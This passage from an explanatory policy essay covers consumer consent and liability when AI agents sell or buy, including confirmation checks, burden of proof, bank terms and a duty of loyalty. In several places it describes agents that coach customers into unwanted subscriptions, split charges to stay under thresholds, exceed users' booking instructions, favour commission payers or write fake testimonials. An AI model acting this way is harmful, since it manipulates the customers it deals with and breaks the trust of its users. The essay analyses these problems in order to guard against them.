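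Subscriptions are one of the harder problems because a customer's permission has to cover many payments. On 1 September 2026, EMVCo (2026), the technical body for card payments, published a draft that would let payment companies consult a shared record of what a customer has authorized, including recurring purchases and running budgets. The draft creates no new duties for companies that sell subscriptions, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that six banks have also called for an auditable record that runs from the customer's instructions to the payment.

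### Won't more checks make people approve without reading?

Repeated requests for approval can make a yes weaker evidence of consent, as the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers suggests. A company should therefore ask only when preventing a possible mistake justifies the interruption.

A rough rule is to ask when

q × L × c > k,

where q is the chance that the user doesn't mean to approve, L is what a mistake would cost her, c is the share of mistakes the check catches, and k is the cost of interrupting her.

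Suppose an assistant reorders $4 of dish soap for Dana, with a 2% chance that she doesn't want it. A check that catches 90% of mistakes would save her about 7 cents on average. For the premium plan, 8 of the 27 yeses in the earlier example were unintended. If a mistaken customer pays for four months before noticing, she loses $60, and the same check saves about $16 per yes on average. If each interruption costs 50 cents, the assistant should buy the soap without checking, and the photo company should ask customers to confirm the plan.

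If the assistant asked about soap and every similar item, the catch rate, c, would fall for the requests that matter. If it fell to 20%, the check on the premium plan would save less than $4.

The estimate of a user's possible loss has to include the whole commitment. Dana pays nothing on the day of the call, so a rule that triggers a check only for payments above $50 would miss her plan, which costs $180 a year. An agent could also keep each charge just below the threshold. The software should therefore add up the charges she has agreed to and always ask her to confirm a new recurring charge. Permission to read her email should also require a check, because it can do lasting harm even though it has no price. The software should use fixed rules to decide which requests are serious, because an agent trained to sell may treat its own offer as minor.

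Design can also slow habituation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite studies in which people took longer to tune out warnings whose appearance varied. In another study they cite, screens that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. People also ignore fewer warnings when the warnings don't interrupt another task, so the photo company should finish Dana's repair before asking about premium. She will be getting ready to leave by then, so the company could send the confirmation for her to read later.

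### Asking customers what they agreed to

A company can test whether its confirmation step works by having someone outside the sales team ask a random sample of buyers, a few days after each sale, the open question from the experiment proposed earlier: what, if anything, did they agree to? In the earlier example, about 4% of confirmed buyers are mistaken if the check works properly and 26% if the agent coaches people through it. In a sample of 50, that means about two mistaken buyers in the first case and 13 in the second, so even a small survey should reveal serious coaching.

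A company needs a larger sample to detect a smaller problem. If 30 of 200 surveyed buyers don't know about the monthly charge, the true share is probably between about 10% and 20%. People who don't answer the survey may be less aware of the purchase than those who do, so a low response rate could hide the problem. The company should immediately offer to cancel the charge for anyone who doesn't know about it.

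The company can also test the confirmation step by planting a wrong price, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command. It could ask paid testers to sign up for the $15 plan and show some of them a confirmation for $150 a month. The share of those testers who approve it would give a rough idea of how many people click without reading.

Refunds and disputed charges come later but cover every customer. The company should record them separately for each version of the script and look for a jump just after the first charge. It should also count refunds that prevented chargebacks, as many of JustAnswer's did. The best comparison is again with customers who bought the same plan from a page that clearly showed the price.

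The company can test the effect of the confirmation step by adding it for a random half of its customers. Suppose sales fall by a quarter in that half. If refunds, disputes and mistaken survey answers also fall sharply, many of the lost sales were probably mistakes. If those measures hardly change, the step is mostly putting off people who wanted the plan, and the company should make the step easier to complete.

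These measurements protect customers only if the company acts on them, and JustAnswer's executives allegedly put sales ahead of their own measurements. A company can make it harder to put sales first by setting a limit before it tests a script, such as 5% of buyers not knowing about the charge, and withdrawing any script that clearly exceeds it, even if that script sells best.

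## Who should have to prove consent, and who should bear the loss?

Suppose Dana asks the photo company for her $15 back, and it refuses and plays her the recording of "okay, sure". The company already has her money, so she has to complain to a regulator, dispute the charge with her card company or go to court. Many people wouldn't bother for $15. Lawmakers can change who has to prove what in such a dispute, and who pays when the evidence doesn't settle it.

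### Enforce the law that exists, or extend it?

The least disruptive policy is to enforce the rules companies already have to follow. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) urged members of the US House Financial Services Committee to support strong enforcement and to watch closely how consumer law applies to AI agents. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce* reports that New York's regulator is also working out how its existing protections apply.

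A rule against hiding a price works the same way whether a person, a web page or an AI agent hides it, and it adds no costs for honest companies. The drawback is delay, as in the JustAnswer case, where the FTC sued almost six years after the earliest complaints it counted.

Some people think even this delay is better than legislating too soon. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) summarizes a symposium of banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates, where several participants wanted the market to develop first and some feared that early answers would become permanent. The association, which represents retail banks, concedes that customers could have little recourse if serious harm came before any new rules.

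A second policy would extend the telephone-selling safeguards to typed chat and to sales calls that customers make themselves. Dana would then have the same protection whether she agreed by typing or speaking, and whether she called about a fault or an advertisement. The FTC's failed "click to cancel" rule was the closest official attempt.

Only some telephone safeguards are worth copying in chat. Typing four digits of a card number would be weaker evidence of consent than reading them aloud, because a browser can fill in the number automatically. This requirement might also cause honest sellers to lose some genuine customers, as it probably did for the telemarketing firm whose sales fell by a quarter. Separate agreement to the price and a complete record of the sale would be more useful, and storing text costs very little.

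Connecticut has adopted something similar for one kind of product. PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI’s Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* (2026) describes a law, in force since 1 October 2026, that covers certain subscriptions to generative AI services. Before a purchase or renewal, the provider must give the customer written notice of the key terms and get written confirmation that the customer accepted them. The state's attorney general can enforce the law. Coverage depends on the product rather than the sales method, so the law would protect someone buying a chatbot subscription but probably not someone whom a chatbot persuades to buy photo storage.

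California's AB 1609 could help customers undo an agreement. From 1 January 2027, businesses with more than $500 million in revenue will have 15 minutes to connect a customer with a person or book a call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Fines can reach $5,000 per violation. Dana could use this to get past an agent that keeps trying to talk her out of cancelling, though the person she reached might refuse the refund too.

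### Making the seller prove consent

In most civil cases, whoever makes a claim must show that it is more likely true than not. If the photo company sued Dana over an unpaid bill, it would have to prove that she had agreed to pay. By charging her stored card first, the company leaves her to bring the claim and prove it. Putting the burden of proof on the seller in either case would remove that advantage.

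US payment law already requires a bank to prove that a customer authorized an electronic transfer she disputes, and credit card issuers have a similar burden, as the Consumer Bankers Association explains. The same reasoning applies to a seller that designs the conversation and keeps the only recording. Faraoni's proposal goes further, because it would presume manipulation as well as hold the company responsible for it.

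The effect of making the seller prove consent depends on what it has to prove. If it only had to prove that Dana said yes, the recording would be enough and nothing would change. But it could almost never prove what she was thinking. A workable rule would require the seller to show that it stated the price and the other main terms, that she expressly agreed to pay, and that the agent said nothing to undermine either step. Independent confirmation would be good evidence that these requirements were met.

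Shifting the burden also makes false denials easier. A customer could use premium for six months, say she never agreed and ask for all her money back. It is unclear how often people would do this. If 2% of genuine buyers did, and every mistaken buyer complained, a careful seller with four mistaken buyers in every 100 would face about six disputes, two of them false. A seller with 30 mistaken buyers in every 100 would face about 31, one of them false. A larger share of the careful seller's disputes would be false, but it would have better records for contesting them.

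If more claims succeeded, complaints would cost companies more and vague scripts would become less profitable. This wouldn't help customers who never notice the charge, so regulators would still have to look for patterns that individual disputes don't reveal.

### What a transcript can prove

A complete transcript of Dana's call, like a complete recording, would be better evidence of what the agent said than of what she decided.

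*Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examines how often chat records show a buyer's decision. Its sample of 317 conversations from a commercial database contained 67 separate cases of people seeking help with a purchase, mostly hotels and travel. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them. Only 18 contained a later message from the user about the same purchase.

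Those 18 conversations included 47 follow-up messages, but no user committed to buying, reported a purchase or abandoned the idea in any of them. The records are therefore consistent with any number of the 67 people having bought something, from none to all.

An AI assistant sorted the conversations without a human check, and the sample was small and selected, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The conversations were also requests for advice, whereas the photo company would have a billing record. But that record would show only what the company's software did, and Dana's complaint is that it acted on a decision she never made.

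Tannenbaum also describes easy mistakes in reading transcripts. One user asked about hotel rates, neighbourhoods and cancellation terms. Those questions could look like a commitment, but a cautious shopper might just as well ask them. Another user rejected the suggested hotels as too expensive and too far away, but didn't give up on the trip. In a third conversation, the assistant wrote first-person testimonials for a cleaning service, which a careless reader could mistake for the user's experience. Software that searches sales calls for signs of agreement could make similar errors thousands of times a day.

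If the seller has the burden of proof, it should lose when the transcript contains an offer but no clear answer, because the customer's silence may mean that she accepted, refused or stepped away from the conversation.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

Another policy would require deployers to keep the agent's conversations, the instructions they gave it and the results of any script tests. An investigator could then get the evidence that is missing from a recording of one call.

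One symposium participant suggested a dispute system modelled on the one for credit reports. A customer could challenge what an AI agent had done and ask for the data behind its decision, which the developer might have to disclose. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that such disputes can be slow, could expose trade secrets and might overwhelm companies if agents make very large numbers of purchases.

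Privacy is a more serious objection. Dana mentions her dead mother on the call, and people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces. Stored conversations can leak, and companies may sell them or use them for advertising. Tannenbaum's data, for example, came from a database of licensed conversations owned by his company, Aiso, which helps brands become more visible in AI answers. He describes the records as de-identified and consent-based, but he did not recheck for his study how that consent was obtained.

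Much of the conflict disappears if the law treats the two kinds of record differently. Companies could keep instructions, script versions and test results for years, because these need not contain much about any customer. A seller that has to prove consent already has a reason to keep the conversations it needs. It could delete the chat about a $4 order and refund anyone who disputes the charge, but keep the chat in which a customer agreed to a $180-a-year subscription.

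Some companies would respond by keeping everything, so the law would also need to limit how long they may store the copies and ban them from using the copies for marketing or training. Saving only the final exchange would protect privacy better, but it would bring back the misleading "verification" tapes. Sending Dana a copy right after the call would be safer, because she would have her own evidence and could notice the charge while it was still easy to cancel.

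### Banks see the payment but not the permission

The evidence problem is different when the user's own assistant does the buying. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a user asking an assistant to plan a $5,000 family holiday. The assistant books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags.

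The user gave the assistant permission to spend, and every company supplied what the assistant ordered for the holiday. Card rules let customers dispute goods that never arrive, but here the fault lies in the assistant's judgement. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, avoids some of this problem by making the user approve each purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear, because people want agents that can finish a task without them.

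The user's bank can see the airline, the hotel and the amounts, but usually not the request for a particular weekend. Payments specialists discussed this problem at a conference in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). They also noted that credit and debit cards give customers different grounds for a dispute, and that an assistant may get more access to a bank account than a purchase requires. Two industry leaders in Pape's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026) said that banks did not design their fraud and identity checks for software acting as the customer.

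Under existing law, who bears a loss can depend on what the customer has told the bank. If Dana lends a friend her debit card to withdraw $20 and the friend takes $200, the bank can generally treat the whole $200 as authorized, unless she had already told it to stop accepting the friend's withdrawals. An AI assistant with her login details seems to be in a similar position to the friend, but it is unclear whether this rule covers software. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that the rule could leave customers with the loss. Lande (2026) warns instead, in *New Reg E Liability*, that purchases by agents could dramatically increase what banks owe.

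Some banks are addressing who bears the loss before the courts do. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports that all three have told customers they may have to pay for an agent's mistakes. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that Citi's new terms treat everything an outside agent does with a customer's account as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent. A bank's terms can't take away rights that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives its customers, so a court might not enforce the part about hacking.

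The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. According to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), US lenders say that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would hurt the banks and help many of the customers they say they are protecting.

### Who could have prevented the loss?

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that US law does not hold an AI agent itself responsible, so a person or company has to pay. Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. It also matters who can spread the cost, since $800 may be a month's food for a family and a negligible sum for an AI company.

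| Who pays | What they could have done | How they can spread the loss | Best case for making them pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Given clear limits and read the confirmation | Hardly at all | The user approved accurate, clearly stated terms |
| Seller | Stated the terms and respected any limits it received | Through prices | Its page or agent misled the user or the user's assistant |
| Agent provider | Tested the software and made it ask when unsure | Through fees or insurance | The assistant ignored or misread a clear instruction |
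| Bank | Questioned an unusual payment or blocked a cancelled permission | Across all its customers | It ignored a limit or warning sign it could see |

Suppose a travel assistant books 10,000 trips a year and gets the weekend wrong on 1% of them. If each mistake costs $800, the total is $80,000 a year. The provider could prevent 80% of these mistakes by comparing every booking with the user's calendar, which would cost $5,000 a year. If users instead spent two minutes checking each booking, they would spend 333 hours a year in total, and some would still miss the error.

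If users bear the losses, the provider spends $5,000 on a check that saves its users $64,000. If the provider bears them, it saves that money itself, so it has a reason to pay for the check. The remaining $16,000 in losses comes to $1.60 a trip, which the provider could add to its price. On these invented numbers, the provider should bear the losses. At the November conference, an enforcement attorney from New York also said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

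The answer changes if the user said only "somewhere warm in June" and then disliked the dates. Users who never bear a loss might also stop giving careful instructions, although there is no sign that Britain's refunds for bank-transfer fraud have made people much less cautious. Some people will build their own assistants, so there may be no provider to pay for their losses.

The photo company is the natural choice to bear the loss from Dana's original call. It wrote the script, could have stated the price in one sentence, and profited from the mistake. Making her bank pay would spread the loss widely, but it would charge people who never deal with sales agents and leave the company with less reason to change its script.

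When the card industry introduced chips, it made the party that had not adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which encouraged everyone to upgrade. A comparable rule might put the loss on an agent provider that failed to send the user's signed limits, or on a shop that received but ignored them. The rule would work less well for a wish such as "near the beach", because a valid signature can't prove that the agent understood it.

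Wagman doubts that the industry will write such a rule by itself, since every company involved would prefer someone else to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association is more hopeful, noting that card networks voluntarily gave customers more protection than the law required because they wanted people to use cards. AI companies have a similar need for trust, but that need may weaken once people depend on their assistants.

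### A duty to serve the user

A human agent generally can't take secret payments from the other side. An estate agent hired by a buyer, for example, must disclose any payment from someone else and get the buyer's consent to it. It is unclear whether the same law covers AI assistants, because its definition of an agent assumes someone who can agree to act for another person. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* argues that these assistants get "more data, more trust, more access, and even less responsibility".

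Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty, with enforceable standards for whose interests an assistant serves, how it discloses paid influence, and how outsiders can check that it followed its instructions. Suppose Dana's assistant picks the premium plan because the photo company pays $20 per sign-up. Under a disclosure rule, the assistant would have to tell her about the $20. A participant in the bankers' symposium suggested a stricter rule that would prohibit the payment itself, modelled on the US ban on kickbacks for mortgage-related referrals.

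The book experiment somewhat supports the stricter version, because warnings and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. An investigator could also test for paid bias by giving an assistant the same requests with and without commissions. But commissions might pay for assistants that people could not otherwise afford, and a slightly biased free assistant could still find Dana a better plan than she would find alone.

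Loyalty does not guarantee consent either, because even a completely loyal assistant can misunderstand what its user wants. The duty of loyalty also wouldn't bind the photo company's sales agent unless that agent claimed to be working for Dana. If it told her, "I'll find the best plan for you", the company should have to keep that promise.

### Decisions for which an AI should not ask

A refund is not enough for some decisions. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI’s Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*, the health-law scholar Bard calls for a US ban on using persuasive AI to obtain consent for biomedical research. Volunteers may take on physical risks for other people's benefit, and returning a payment cannot undo an experimental operation. A ban would also spare regulators from deciding, for each conversation, whether an agent had explained the study or manipulated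 the volunteer.

Its drawback is that volunteers could lose a useful source of answers. An AI can explain a study in someone's own language at any hour and repeat the explanation as often as they like, while a busy recruiter may have targets to meet and hurry through the form. The evidence that AI is unusually persuasive about health is also mixed. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, AI persuaded no more people to give up money for a supplement trial than written cards did.

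A narrower rule could let an AI answer questions but require a person with no stake in recruitment to ask the volunteer for consent. The AI's answers could still influence the volunteer, so the person asking would need to check what the volunteer had understood. A similar rule might suit loans that put someone's home at risk. It would be excessive for photo storage, where a clear price and an easy refund can prevent or fix most mistakes.

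### The cost of new rules

Every added check makes an assistant less convenient, and therefore less useful. Wagman calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button, not an agent". Someone who has trouble using websites, or hates shopping, might reasonably prefer an occasional wrong order to a dozen questions a day.

Fixed costs favour large companies. If storing conversations, handling disputes and commissioning audits cost $20,000 a year, a seller with a million subscribers would pay two cents per subscriber, while a seller with 1,000 would pay $20, more than Dana's monthly charge. Licensing could burden small sellers much more. Another symposium participant proposed state licences for AI providers like those for companies that transmit money. Those licences can cost more than $1 million and take two years to obtain across the country.

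Lawmakers could exempt small companies, as California's revenue threshold does, but a small company can rent the same persuasive agent as a large one. It might be better to exempt small companies only from the audits and long-term storage, and still require every seller to state the price, ask for separate agreement, and refund customers when it can't show that it did both.
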